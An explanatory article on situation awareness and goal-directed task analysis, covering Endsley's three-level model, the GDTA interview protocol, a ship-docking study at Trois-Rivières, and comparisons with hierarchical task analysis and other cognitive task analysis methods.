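# Situation-awareness-oriented design and goal-directed task analysis

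## What situation awareness is and how a design method grew from it

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's current understanding of what is happening in a changing situation, what it means for their task and what will probably happen next. Pilots, air traffic controllers, anaesthetists, power-grid operators and military commanders all need it because the situation keeps changing while they decide what to do. Situation-awareness-oriented design (SA-oriented design) is a method for building displays and controls that help such people stay aware. Mica Endsley, an American engineer and former Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, developed it from the late 1980s onwards. Designers find out what the operator needs to know, apply a set of principles for presenting that information, and then measure whether people using the new display know it.

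### The three levels

*Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994) uses the definition of situation awareness (SA) that Endsley had published a few years earlier. SA means noticing the relevant things "within a volume of time and space" (Level 1), understanding what they mean (Level 2) and projecting what state they will soon be in (Level 3). The "volume of time and space" is the limited region and period that a given job concerns. A controller, for instance, is responsible for a block of airspace with fixed borders.

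A driver coming up behind a bus at a stop sees that the doors have closed and the indicator has begun to flash (Level 1). She understands that the bus has finished loading and that its driver wants to leave (Level 2). She expects it to pull out in front of her within a couple of seconds and can tell whether the oncoming lane will be clear by then (Level 3). A learner might see the same doors and indicator and still be surprised when the bus moves.

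Controllers call this kind of understanding "the picture". Endsley and Rodgers studied en route controllers in the United States, who handle aircraft on the long middle stretch between airports. At Level 1, a controller knows each aircraft's identity, position, altitude, heading and speed, along with the weather, pilots' requests and any emergency. At Level 2, she combines these facts, so she notices when an aircraft has strayed from its assigned altitude or when a change to one flight affects another. At Level 3, she looks ahead. If three aircraft are on course to come too close together, she needs to know what airspace will be free when she reroutes them and where else a conflict may develop. Seeing this early gives her time to choose a good course of action.

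Endsley and Rodgers sorted what controllers need to know into the three levels. Each entry is an SA requirement, which is information the operator needs for some decision. The table shows a few of them, regrouped by topic.

| Topic | Level 1 (perception) | Level 2 (comprehension) | Level 3 (projection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the assigned path | Altitude, heading, groundspeed, rate of climb or descent | Size of any deviation; time until the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude or heading | Position at a later time, under the current assignment or a possible new one |
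| Separation | Position and altitude of each aircraft | Present distance between aircraft, and how it compares with the prescribed limit | Distance between aircraft along their projected routes |
| Weather | Area and altitudes affected, intensity, winds | Effect on safety, routing and the controller's workload | Direction and speed of movement; whether it is strengthening or weakening |

The levels are less distinct than they look in a table. Endsley and Rodgers, for example, list an aircraft's "projected time in airspace" under Level 2, although it is a forecast. This matters little to a designer, because at either level the choice is whether the software works the item out from the raw data or the controller does so in her head.

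Endsley also distinguishes SA from the decision that follows it. An experienced controller with a wrong picture of the situation can make a bad decision, and better displays can help a good deal with that. They help less when a beginner has a correct picture but doesn't know what to do next, since the beginner mainly needs training. There is some evidence that awareness matters in practice. Endsley and Rodgers cite a 1993 study by Rodgers and Nye of operational errors in air traffic control, which found that errors tended to be less severe when the controller knew that one was developing. This is a correlation, though, and errors that build up slowly may be both easier to notice and less severe.

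### What limits awareness, and what helps

Endsley set out her theory in the 1995 paper *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, where she treats attention and working memory as the main bottlenecks. People can attend to only a few things at once. Working memory, which holds and combines facts for a short time, is also small, so an operator who has to remember four altitudes while comparing two headings will soon forget something.

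Goals and mental models reduce the mental load. A mental model is a learned understanding of how something behaves, such as what bus drivers do after they close the doors. A good one lets a person go from a cue to its meaning, and then to a forecast, without reasoning through every step. Endsley's 2012 slides, *The Role of Situation Awareness and Cognitive Engineering in Future Weapon Requirements*, show the process as a loop. A person's goal determines which mental model they use, and the model guides where they look and how they interpret what they find. Their new understanding may then lead them to change goals.

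The loop can fail if the person never looks beyond the current goal. Endsley and Rodgers recount a near-collision between two airliners, a DC-10 and an L-1011. The controller knew that the two jets might conflict, but became busy with secondary tasks, stopped following the situation and did not mention it to the controller who took over. One of the pilots avoided the other aircraft at the last minute, with a manoeuvre so violent that it injured twenty-four people. Endsley and Rodgers conclude that a controller may give some elements lower priority but always needs some awareness of them, or she cannot tell when they have become urgent again. SA-oriented design therefore has to provide both detail on the current task and a view of everything else, even though these two needs compete.

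### The information gap

Modern systems produce far more data than people can use in the time they have. Endsley calls the difference between the data produced and the information needed the "information gap". To close it, an operator has to find the relevant data, sort and integrate them, and turn them into information that bears on the decision. More sensors and faster networks do not reduce this work and may well add to it. In the 2012 slides, she calls the critical stretch "the last 18 inches", roughly the distance from the screen to the operator's head. Even when a network delivers every relevant fact to the screen, the operator may not understand them in time.

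Endsley blames the gap on technology-centred design, in which engineers give each new sensor or subsystem its own display and leave the operator to adapt. A command post might have one screen for radar tracks, another for weather and a third for reports from ground units. Each may work well, but an officer who wants to know whether a storm will delay the relief of a threatened unit must read all three, remember the figures and combine them, because nobody has designed that part of the job. When the officer gets it wrong, investigators record "human error". Endsley believes that investigators attribute 60 to 80% of errors in complex systems to the operator, and that poor design induces most of these.

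User-centred design starts instead with the decisions the person has to make. The designer integrates the data around those decisions and presents the result in a form that people can take in quickly. Endsley warns in the same slides that putting all the data on one large screen does not achieve this. The officer would still have to do the same arithmetic, even with fewer places to look.

Studies of errors give this diagnosis some support. Rodgers and Nye traced 57% of the operational errors they investigated to problems involving the radar display. Controllers had misidentified information in 14% of all the errors and had made inappropriate use of displayed data in 47%, with some errors involving both problems. Endsley and Rodgers class the inappropriate use of displayed data as a failure of Level 2 or Level 3 SA. In Endsley's own breakdown of SA errors among pilots and controllers, half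 of the Level 1 failures similarly came from not monitoring or observing data that were present. The exact percentages deserve some caution because investigators assign such categories after the event and can disagree about where an error belongs, but the pattern is evidence against the idea that operators mostly lack data.

### Three parts that feed one another

SA-oriented design consists of requirements analysis, design by principles, and measurement. SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, presents them in this order in *Design*, a web page on its services. The order matters because each part supplies the material for the next.

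Requirements analysis relies on goal-directed task analysis (GDTA), in which analysts interview experienced operators and break the job down into goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision needs. This produces a list of SA requirements, sorted by level. Analysts keep the list as free of technology as they can, because requirements copied from existing screens would lead to the same screens again. Endsley and Rodgers, for example, recorded what controllers would ideally like to know, whether or not the equipment of 1994 could supply it, and left out how controllers would get that information.

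The designer then applies the principles to the list. One Level 2 requirement in the air traffic list is the difference between the actual separation of two aircraft and the prescribed limit. A conventional display might give the position and altitude of both aircraft and leave the subtraction to the controller. One of Endsley's principles is to present Level 2 information directly, so the designer would have the software calculate and display the margin. Another is to organise information around goals, so the margin would appear beside the other information a controller needs to keep aircraft apart, whichever sensor or database it came from.

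To find out whether a prototype works, researchers have operators use it in a simulation and check what they know about the situation. They most often use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks questions drawn from the same list of requirements. A researcher might ask the controllers which pairs of aircraft are about to come too close. If they can give the positions but cannot name the pairs, the problem is comprehension, and the designer knows which part of the display to revise. Endsley recommends testing early and repeatedly, from rapid prototypes to field trials. The list is also useful in training, because it describes what a competent operator keeps track of.

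Using one list for both design and testing makes the process coherent, but any gap in the list affects both. If the interviews miss something important, the designer will leave it off the display and the researcher will not ask about it. Operators could then score well on awareness but handle a real emergency badly. Performance measures, such as errors and response time, provide a check that does not depend on the list.

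### From fighter cockpits to a textbook

The method grew out of military aviation. Endsley published her definition in the late 1980s, and in a 1988 paper she made SA an explicit aim of design and proposed ways to evaluate designs against it. In 1993 she published an analysis of what fighter pilots need to know in air-to-air combat. A year later, Endsley and Rodgers used the same procedure to study air traffic controllers, and the US Federal Aviation Administration issued their study as a report. Two 1995 papers, one on theory and one on measurement, became the field's standard references. Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness*, reviewed their influence and found that other researchers had applied the concept to training, error analysis and design. The publication list of SA Technologies includes later papers on work outside the cockpit, such as electricity transmission (2007), the control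 of several unmanned vehicles at once (2008) and anaesthesia (2013).

Endsley, Bolte and Jones published the full method as a book in 2003. *Designing for Situation Awareness* brought together the theory, the design principles and the evaluation of designs. The second edition, by Endsley and Jones in 2012, had 50 principles and added chapters on training and on unmanned and remotely operated vehicles. In the third edition, Endsley and Jones (2025) add artificial intelligence to the chapter on automation, now titled "Automation, AI and Situation Awareness", and work through the method in chapters on driving, healthcare, command and control, and augmented reality. The number of principles has risen to 60, according to the Portobello Bookshop's listing.

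Not everyone accepts the three-level model that underlies the design method. Endsley holds that SA exists only in the mind of the operator. The main objection, pressed by Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues, is that awareness in real work is spread across several people and their equipment, so an account of what one person has in mind leaves much of it out. Endsley replied to her critics in 2015 in "Situation awareness misconceptions and misunderstandings", and the argument has continued since. Researchers can judge the design method without settling this dispute, by testing whether people notice more and perform better with the displays it produces.

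## How a goal-directed task analysis is carried out

Analysts record a GDTA as a chart with the operator's overall goal at the top, branching into main goals and subgoals. The chart lists the decisions under each subgoal and the SA requirements under each decision. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) includes a GDTA protocol by Debra Jones and Mica Endsley.

Jones and Endsley offer goal-directed task analysis (GDTA) because traditional task analysis mainly records people's physical actions and their order. Operators in a changing situation seldom follow a fixed sequence. They switch between several goals and pick up information for one while working on another. A GDTA chart therefore has no timeline, and it doesn't rank the goals because their priority changes with the situation.

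### Goals, decisions and requirements

A goal is an objective that is essential to the job and takes thought to reach. For an army operations officer, the overall goal is to plan and execute the mission. Jones and Endsley divide this into three main goals: develop a plan, provide ongoing operations, and accomplish the mission with the fewest casualties. The second of these has subgoals such as placing units well, protecting the force and monitoring the battlefield. Most jobs have three to six main goals. Analysts number goals and subgoals like an outline (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) only to help people find their place.

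The goals in the analysis include items such as predicting the enemy's next move, but not tasks such as filling in a report or calling a colleague. Tasks are kept out because they change with technology. A pilot in an automated cockpit navigates very differently from a pilot in an older one, but both need to know where the aircraft is and how far it has strayed from its course. A chart of tasks would go out of date with each new cockpit. Experts naturally talk about tasks in interviews, so the analyst has to ask what each task is for.

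Analysts write each decision as a question that should require the operator to combine several facts. Yes-or-no questions usually fail this test. Jones and Endsley reject "Does the commander have all the information needed on enemy courses of action?" and accept "how will enemy courses of action affect friendly objectives?" They also reject any question that a single fact, such as an aircraft's present altitude, would answer, because that fact is itself a requirement.

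The yes-or-no test allows some questions that could be answered in one word. In one of the protocol's examples, an intelligence officer must work out whether his assets can collect the information he needs, and the decision on his chart reads "Can I safely deploy my assets?" It presumably qualifies because he would first have to weigh the terrain, the weather and the enemy's likely moves. Whether the answer requires any synthesis matters more than the question's wording, which an analyst can easily change ("How much risk would my assets run?").

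The SA requirements are whatever information helps answer the question. As in the air traffic study, analysts include information that no current system supplies and leave out its sources, since these differ between operators. The wording has to be exact, so "friendly assets" or "enemy assets" is better than "assets".

Jones and Endsley treat the three levels mostly as an aid to the analyst's thinking and advise against worrying much about borderline cases. A decision that concerns only the present may have no Level 3 requirement.

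### From the first documents to a draft

The protocol has eight steps. In step 1, the analysts review the domain by reading job descriptions, manuals and performance standards. They learn the vocabulary, which makes the interviews go more smoothly and gives them some credibility with the experts. They risk forming an idea of the operator's goals from the documents and then listening only for what confirms it.

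Official documents can shape a chart, as they did in *Using Goal Directed Task Analysis to Identify Situation Awareness Requirements*, a study of advanced paramedics in England. Abd Hamid and Waterson read the ambulance service's documents and spent 40 hours riding along with two paramedics. They took the overall goal, delivering care at the right time and in the right place, from a Department of Health publication. But the service judged its paramedics by response times, which emphasized reaching the patient quickly. Abd Hamid and Waterson suspected that the paramedics might not share this emphasis, and noted that a measure of clinical outcomes would shift it to how an episode of care ends. People who agreed on the overall goal could therefore still disagree about which of the goals below it mattered most.

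Step 2 is the first round of interviews. Jones and Endsley give several practical rules for it:

- Interview experts one at a time if possible. In a group, the most talkative person may dominate, and disagreements about goals can disrupt the session.
- Send two interviewers. One can ask questions while the other reviews the notes, so less of the expert's time goes to waste. They can also build the chart together afterwards, since both heard the same conversation.
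- Keep each session to two hours at most, because interviewers get tired.
- Limit the number of interviews in a day. The analysts need time to update their notes and charts, or the next expert will be answering questions about an old draft.
- Write down follow-up questions as they occur. Most interviewers who rely on memory forget them until they are back at their desks organising the chart.

In step 3, the analysts turn their notes into a preliminary goal hierarchy. They can start a new page for each topic and copy the relevant statements onto it until clusters that look like goals appear. The overall goal is usually easy to identify, but dividing it up takes judgment. Jones and Endsley call this part an art and recommend not spending long on the first version, since the analysts will probably have to rearrange it after later interviews.

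Practitioners have found this stage hard to learn from published work. In *Goal Directed Task Analysis*, a discussion on a human factors forum, Dulude (2024) asked how others got from interview notes to a hierarchy, because the literature she had reviewed lacked the details. Endsley replied that her team usually drafts the goal structure after the first interview, fills in what it can, and uses the gaps to decide what to ask next. Experts tend to concentrate on different goals, so each new interview adds to a different part of the chart. Another practitioner, Guliz Tokadli, described a more formal procedure in which she tagged passages with text-analysis software and reviewed the coding with engineers from other disciplines to reduce her bias. Nasser-Dine (2021), in *A Systematic Method to Perform Goal Directed Task Analysis*, argues that the lack of explicit guidelines can lead analysts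 to produce incomplete or mistaken lists.

Step 4 adds the decisions and requirements. The analysts link each statement in their notes to a goal, then go back to the manuals to fill gaps. But manuals mostly describe procedures, and experts know things that no procedure contains. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift using a method that wasn't in the forecasting manual. She looked towards the city centre and counted how many floors of the buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, she expected no flights until after lunch.

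### Probing upwards and downwards

When analysts ask experts what they need to know, the experts often list raw data. A pilot may say "altitude, airspeed, pitch". The analyst then asks why the pilot needs the altitude, and the pilot might explain that it shows whether the aircraft has departed from its assigned altitude and where it is relative to the terrain. Both are Level 2 requirements that the first answer left out. Analysts ask these follow-up questions because the chart would otherwise list little more than the existing instruments.

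Sometimes the expert starts with a judgment instead. For example, an officer may say that he needs to know the enemy's strengths. The analyst then asks what he needs to know about the enemy to determine those strengths. Interviewers also listen for predictions, because experts may make them in passing. "Where is everyone at?" indicates a Level 1 requirement, the location of the troops, while "Where will the enemy strike next?" indicates a Level 3 requirement, the projected location of an attack.

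The same information often appears under many goals, so Jones and Endsley use callouts, which are titled blocks that the analyst defines once and then refers to by name. In the protocol's example, the intelligence officer's chart has the word "Weather" under the decision about deploying assets, and a separate block lists what it covers, including winds, visibility, cloud ceiling, icing, tides and phases of the moon. A callout can also stand for a whole subgoal that serves more than one goal. Callouts keep the chart readable, make entries consistent and save the interviewers from discussing the same subgoal twice.

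Callouts lose some detail because they list the same items for every decision. The weather block always includes tides, for example, though an officer deciding whether to send a ground team into the desert has little use for them. Displaying the whole block wherever "Weather" appears would add clutter, so someone still has to identify which items matter for each decision.

### Revision and validation

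In step 5, the analysts take the draft back to experts. They first show the goal hierarchy and ask whether anything is missing, then go through one section in detail. They typically ask what else the expert needs to know to make an assessment and how a particular piece of data helps answer the question. Jones and Endsley advise against showing anyone the entire chart, because it can look overwhelmingly complex.

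In step 6, the analysts revise the chart. If several experts say a low-level goal is important, the analysts may move it up. They also merge goals that are much the same, such as planning and replanning, but keep all the requirements from both. In step 7, they repeat the interviews and revisions until the chart is comprehensive. They update it between experts because crossed-out entries and scribbled notes confuse the next reader. The whole process commonly takes 3 to 10 sessions, depending on how complex the job is.

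In step 8, a larger group of experts checks the final version for errors and omissions. Some will say they never use certain information or pursue certain subgoals. The analysts keep these entries if other experts use them, because one person may never have been in the situation where they matter. Jones and Endsley also suggest watching experienced people at work or in a simulator. The analysts should be able to trace what they see back to the chart. If an operator looks for information that the chart does not contain, the analysts find out why.

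The observations matter because an expert's approval is weak evidence. Elsewhere in the same volume, Hoffman discusses the problem of asking practitioners whether a model of their reasoning is right. They may agree to please the interviewer, or the model may influence how they describe their thinking. He also reports that questions about a specific past case work better than questions about what people typically do. Both points apply to a GDTA, where experts spend much of the later interviews commenting on somebody else's draft.

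In practice, researchers shorten the procedure. Abd Hamid and Waterson interviewed 15 paramedics and three dispatch staff, but could see each paramedic only once because the work was unpredictable. They had each paramedic check the structure that emerged from the earlier interviews. This makes good use of limited time, but the people interviewed early can't comment on what later ones add.

### Docking a ship at Trois-Rivières

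Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021), in *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*, applied the method to a single docking manoeuvre on the Saint Lawrence River in Canada. Ships there must take on a local pilot who knows the waters. The pilot must plan well ahead because a large ship can need up to 30 minutes to stop. Wharf 16 at the port of Trois-Rivières is especially awkward because it lies at right angles to the river, so the ship has to turn 90 degrees to enter. A ship longer than the wharf also needs tugboats.

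Eight pilots with an average of 13.9 years of experience took part. The team prepared an interview guide and a preliminary task analysis with another expert who had worked for over 20 years. They then interviewed each pilot by video call for one to two hours, using a recording of a docking and charts of the wharf to help the pilots remember.

Haffaci's master's thesis, *Exigences de la conscience de la situation du pilote de navire* (2023), reproduces the interview guide. The interviewers asked the pilot what he was trying to achieve with each action, how he knew that he had the situation under control, and how he would know that he was drifting away from his goal. They asked for one docking that had gone well and one that had caused trouble. They also asked what he would change on the ship if he had a magic wand, which is a good way to identify information that present equipment does not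 supply. They then discussed the draft goals with him and asked whether the wording matched his own. However, they had already emailed him the draft, so it could have influenced his earlier answers.

The analysis produced 8 main goals and 50 subgoals and decisions, with 80 requirements under them at Level 1, 26 at Level 2 and 10 at Level 3. The main goals range from preparing a docking plan and obtaining permission to positioning the ship at the dock. Some of them might not pass the protocol's own test. For instance, "Moor the tugs to the vessel" is a physical task, and a port that controls large ships differently might not need it.

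The sixth main goal is to make the turn in the basin. Its first subgoal is to determine where the turn should begin, which requires the pilot to decide at which position to start swinging the ship. This is a proper GDTA decision because the pilot cannot make it from a single reading. The Level 1 entries are less satisfactory because Haffaci and colleagues list visual exploration, the electronic chart display, and feedback from the officer at the bow, which are sources of information that the protocol excludes. A version without reference to technology might list the distance from the bow to the corner of the wharf and the room available for the stern, however the pilot learned them.

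The next subgoal is to carry out the turn. The published extract has no question for it, but one might ask how the ship will swing at its present speed in this current. The requirements cover all three levels:

| Level | What the pilot needs to know to make the turn |
|---|---|
| 1 (perception) | Force and direction of the river current and of the wind; how the ship handles; actual and desired position; actual and desired speed over the ground; wheel; engine power |
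| 2 (comprehension) | Effect of wind and current on drift and on the extent of the turn; effect of the ship's characteristics on its rate of turn; effect of ground speed on the turn; gap between actual and desired ground speed; engine power for correcting that gap |
| 3 (projection) | Expected ground speed at the turn; expected position at the turn; expected size and speed of the swing |

Suppose the ship is moving at two knots over the ground and the pilot wants one. The two speeds are Level 1 information, and the excess of one knot is Level 2. To judge whether the excess matters, he must also consider how the current and the ship's handling will affect the turn. He uses all this to predict where the ship will be when it starts to swing and how quickly it will come round. If he expects it to pass too close to the corner of the wharf, he can reduce power or use the tugs while there is still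 time.

The totals depend partly on how the analysts group items. For the same docking study, Haffaci's thesis counts 112, 45 and 17 requirements at the three levels, or 64, 22 and 8 after she merges duplicates. The conference paper's figures of 80, 26 and 10 lie in between. Such totals are a poor measure of a job's complexity, but the repetitions can still guide design. The ship's actual and desired position appears seven times at Level 1, more than any other item, and expected position is the most frequent entry at Level 3. A designer could reasonably conclude that the pilot should always be able to see the ship's actual, desired and expected positions.

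Haffaci and colleagues acknowledge three limits. The pilots described the manoeuvre from memory, and the pandemic prevented the team from watching them work, so the analysis may be missing skills that the pilots use but cannot put into words. All the pilots were highly experienced, and less experienced ones may direct their attention elsewhere. The study covered only the pilots' own awareness, not the awareness they share with the bridge officers and tugboat crews, even though docking depends on communication between them.

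The thesis partly addresses the lack of observation. In a second study, Haffaci recorded eight other pilots anchoring a ship in a simulator at Quebec and interviewed each within a week. Before merging, she counted 110 requirements at Level 1, almost the same as for the docking, but far more at Level 2 (74) and Level 3 (28). Perhaps pilots can explain their reasoning more fully when they have a recent attempt to talk about. But the manoeuvre was also different, so the comparison cannot show whether this explains the increase.

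According to Haffaci, a GDTA is also limited because it does not record the order of tasks, which is essential for telling apart the pilots' two ways of docking when they came downstream. In the traditional method, they go past the wharf, turn the ship through 180 degrees to face the current and then enter the basin. In the other, they turn directly towards the wharf while a tug keeps the ship from drifting. The two methods have similar information requirements and nearly the same goals, with one extra goal for the traditional method.

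The order also affects safety. The traditional method includes a pause when the ship is stationary over the riverbed and the pilot can reassess the situation, but the direct method does not. One interview included an account of an accident during a direct approach, when the stern tug had trouble attaching its line and the ship kept moving. By the time the tug was attached, the ship was going too fast and pulled the tug under the propeller. The GDTA chart has entries for the tugs and the ship's speed, but it does not show that the pilot must have the tug secured before he loses the chance to stop. An analyst would need a timeline or a conventional task analysis to show that.

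### What the designer receives

Jones and Endsley expect the finished chart to help designers see which information belongs together because it supports the same decision. For the turn at Trois-Rivières, that means the wind, the current, the ship's position and its ground speed, even if they come from different instruments. The Level 2 and Level 3 entries show what the software could work out for the pilot, such as the gap between his actual and desired speed or his expected position at the start of the turn. The chart does not determine the screen layout, which has to be designed separately.

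The chart should also help the designer find cues for the operator to switch goals. Haffaci's longer version of the turn includes a check that the tugs are not too close to the wharf. If they are, they will have to leave, and the ship may then hit the wharf. The distance between tug and wharf is therefore a cue to stop concentrating on the swing of the ship and deal with the tugs. But the standard chart has no place to mark such cues, since it leaves out priority. Analysts have to ask the experts about these cues and add a note, or the designer will see the distance as one more Level 1 item in a long list.

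The wording of the requirements also affects how easily researchers can turn them into test questions. Haffaci and colleagues did their analysis to write a SAGAT questionnaire, and some of their entries already read like questions with set answers, such as the effect of wind and current on drift ("low, neutral, high"). Researchers can check a pilot's answer about the ship's speed against the simulator's record. But if he says that the current has a "high" effect on the turn, the record alone doesn't show whether he is right, so they need an agreed threshold or another expert's judgment.

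## Goal-directed task analysis compared with other methods, and its reliability

GDTA is a form of cognitive task analysis (CTA), a family of methods for finding out what skilled people know and how they judge a situation. Designers can instead use hierarchical task analysis (HTA), which is older and more widely known, or interview experts about difficult cases. These methods produce quite different material, even when applied to the same small task.

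### Hierarchical task analysis

Researchers developed HTA in the 1960s to understand the skills behind complex, non-repetitive work, according to *The development and testing of a semi-automated Hierarchical Task Analysis process*. The analyst breaks an overall goal into sub-goals, then into operations such as reading a dial or pressing a switch. Plans specify when to carry out each part, using a fixed sequence ("do 1, then 2"), a condition ("if the alarm sounds, do 3") or a loop ("repeat 2 until the tank is full").

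An analyst could keep dividing operations forever, since "press the switch" includes moving an arm and a finger. The usual rule is to stop when the probability of inadequate performance (P) multiplied by its cost (C) is acceptably small. Usability BoK, an online reference for usability practitioners, calls this the P × C rule. If a controller misfiles a note once in 20 attempts and loses a few seconds each time, that operation needs no further analysis. A misheard altitude may happen only once in a thousand calls, but it could lead to a collision, so the analyst breaks the radio call into smaller steps to see where the mistake could arise. Analysts rarely have exact figures for P or C, so in practice they use the rule to guide their judgment.

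The material for an HTA comes from documents, observation and interviews. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's guide *Hierarchical Task Analysis* advises analysts to look closely at technology, teamwork, decision-making and the constraints on the task. The result is a numbered outline or tree diagram with plans, which can be hard to read and maintain. In *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies*, Huddlestone and Stanton identify features of the usual notations that may cause difficulty for readers and analysts, and propose new notations.

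For a display designer, HTA's main gap is that it leaves out the thinking behind the plans. A plan may include the rule "if a conflict is likely, do 2", but the designer needs to know how the controller can tell that one is likely.

### Methods that start with difficult cases

The critical decision method is an interview about one demanding incident that the expert remembers well. Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit*, a handbook from the US research organisation MITRE, describe four passes through the incident, which together take 90 minutes to two hours or more:

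1. The expert picks an incident in which she made important decisions and tells the story from beginning to end.
2. She and the interviewer build a timeline, marking the points where her understanding changed or she made a decision.
3. They go through the timeline again, and the interviewer asks about the cues, information and goals behind each decision.
4. The interviewer asks what she would have done if something had been different, such as losing contact with a colleague.

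Hoffman gives a shorter version for a first meeting, based on the expert's most recent problem. His probes include where the information came from, whether she pictured the problem, and how she knew whether to trust any guidance she consulted.

The interviews yield detailed accounts of a few decisions, including options the expert rejected. Analysts can collect these in a decision requirements table, which lists what makes each decision hard, the cues and strategies people use, and ways a new system might help. The accounts leave out anything that played no part in the chosen incidents or that the expert has forgotten. Routine decisions also get little attention because the interviewer asks for unusual cases.

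Applied cognitive task analysis, which Militello and Hutton published in 1998, is a set of three shorter interviews. In the task diagram interview, practitioners break a job into three to six steps and identify which need difficult judgment. The knowledge audit covers what experts can do that beginners cannot, with questions about noticing anomalies, anticipating events and recognizing when equipment is misleading. In the simulation interview, the expert works through a scenario and explains what she thinks is happening at each major event, what she would do, which cues matter and what a beginner might get wrong.

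All three interviews would take between two and a half and five hours per person, based on the times given by Dominguez and colleagues. They recommend at least three or four experts for the second and third interviews. The team gets a diagram of the job and tables of examples, cues, strategies and likely errors. However, easy steps are dropped early, even though an operator may still need information to carry them out. In the simulation interview, unlike in the critical decision method, several experts respond to the same events, so the team can compare their answers, but the interview covers only what the scenario contains.

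### One pair of aircraft, three analyses

This invented example illustrates the differences. Aircraft A is flying level at 33,000 feet. Aircraft B is about to climb from 29,000 to 37,000 feet, and their routes cross in five minutes. The controller must keep them at least 1,000 feet apart vertically where they cross.

An HTA might look like this:

- 0\. Keep A and B apart. *Plan: do 1 throughout. If a conflict is likely, do 2, 3 and 4 in order. If the aircraft does not comply, return to 2.*
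- 1\. Monitor the two aircraft.
- 2\. Choose an instruction.
- 3\. Give the instruction. *Plan: do 3.1 to 3.3 in order. If the read-back is wrong, repeat from 3.2.*
  - 3.1 Call the pilot by radio.
  - 3.2 State the new altitude.
  - 3.3 Check that the pilot reads it back correctly.
- 4\. Check that the aircraft complies.

For the critical decision method, the analyst would need a controller who had handled a difficult case of this kind. Her account might produce this timeline:

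| Minutes before crossing | Event | The controller's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | B begins to climb | She expected about 1,500 feet a minute, enough to take B well above A |
| 4 | B has gained only 800 feet | She remembered that heavily loaded aircraft climb slowly in hot weather, and realised that B would reach A's altitude at the crossing |
| 3½ | She stops B's climb at 32,000 feet | She considered turning A, but there was a storm to the north |

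When asked what she would have done if B's pilot had not answered, she says she would have turned A south. She adds that a beginner might have assumed a normal rate of climb and looked away.

In a GDTA, the goal might be to avoid conflicts between aircraft, with the decision "How will B's climb affect its separation from A?" The analyst would list the information it requires:

| Level | SA requirements |
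|---|---|
| 1 (perception) | Altitude, position, speed and route of each aircraft; assigned altitudes; rate of climb |
| 2 (comprehension) | Present separation compared with the required minimum; whether B is climbing as expected |
| 3 (projection) | Separation when the routes cross |

The GDTA helps most directly with designing the display. Four minutes before the crossing, B is at 29,800 feet and A is 3,200 feet higher, well over the minimum separation. But if B keeps climbing at 800 feet a minute, it will be at 33,000 feet when the routes cross, and the vertical separation will be zero. Showing only the present separation would be falsely reassuring, so the designer should show the projected separation too.

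The controller's story explains why she became suspicious, and it might lead the designer to add B's weight or the air temperature to the requirements. The HTA includes the read-back, a safety check that the GDTA leaves out because it is a task. None of the three is complete. The HTA could have been much closer to the GDTA if its author had broken down "monitor the two aircraft" by what the controller needs to find out.

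### Sequence and technology

Endsley argues for GDTA partly because she considers traditional task analysis too sequential and too closely tied to current equipment. The National Research Council's *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007) gives this some independent support. The Council argues that starting from a list of tasks works well when designers can specify the tasks and conditions in advance, as they can for a cash machine, but that unanticipated situations arise in process plants and military command systems.

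The Council makes this argument for work domain analysis, which describes the goals and constraints of the system itself, and it also applies to GDTA to some extent. Experts can tell an analyst what information they have needed before and what they can imagine needing. They can use a GDTA chart to combine that information in a new order, but the chart may still lack information that matters only in an unprecedented failure.

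Defenders of HTA can reply that it is organised by goals too. *Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) describes it as a way to represent a system's sub-goals, based on a theory of performance. Stanton is not neutral, as he is one of the main critics of Endsley's theory, but the structure of HTA supports his description. Its conditional plans also allow for changes of course, as in the example above, where the controller acts only if a conflict is likely. Researchers have extended HTA to SA requirements by adding the information needed for each operation. For "check that the aircraft complies", an analyst would add the actual altitude, the assigned altitude and the difference between them.

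The criticism that HTA is too sequential is therefore unfair to the method, though it may be fair to many analyses that use it. Plans do, however, become awkward when any goal can interrupt any other. Five such goals allow 20 possible switches between them, and a plan that gave the conditions for each would be hard to follow. The analyst can instead write "do 1 to 5 as required", but that plan adds little to what a GDTA chart already shows.

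Endsley's point about technology is better supported. According to Usability BoK, HTA is limited partly because it focuses on existing tasks and is not predictive. How much this matters depends on how detailed the analysis is. If controllers began sending instructions by text, "call the pilot by radio" would be out of date, but "keep A and B apart" would still apply, as it would after any change of equipment. GDTA avoids this problem only if analysts follow its rules, which they did not always do in the ship-docking study.

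### Sorting items into levels

A GDTA analyst also has to assign each requirement to a level. In a 2021 paper, Nasser-Dine, Alexandre Moïse and James Lapalme examined how analysts do this by reviewing 87 GDTA studies from 1993 to 2019, in fields including aviation, medicine and the military. (Their selection figures leave 85 after duplicates and inaccessible papers are removed.) None of the studies gave explicit rules for assigning items to levels. Most repeated Endsley's general definitions and presented a finished list.

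One of their examples comes from a 2001 analysis by Strater and colleagues of what an army platoon leader needs to know. The analysis puts "enemy strength" at Level 2 and "enemy combat power" at Level 3 without explaining why. It also puts enemy weaknesses at Level 2 and enemy vulnerabilities at Level 3. An officer might be able to defend this, perhaps because combat power concerns what a force could do in a coming fight. Without a stated reason, though, another analyst cannot tell whether the difference is deliberate.

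Nasser-Dine and his co-authors propose rules based on ISO 15939, an international standard for planning and evaluating measurements in systems and software engineering. It describes four kinds of result, which they match to the levels of SA:

| ISO 15939 term | Meaning | Example | SA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base measure | The value of one attribute | An aircraft's altitude | 1 |
| Derived measure | A value calculated from two or more base measures | Vertical distance between two aircraft | 1 |
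| Indicator | An assessment of measures in relation to a goal | Whether that distance meets the required minimum | 2 |
| Information product | An interpretation that a decision-maker can use | Whether the situation is safe now, or will be in two minutes | 2 if about the present, 3 if about the future |

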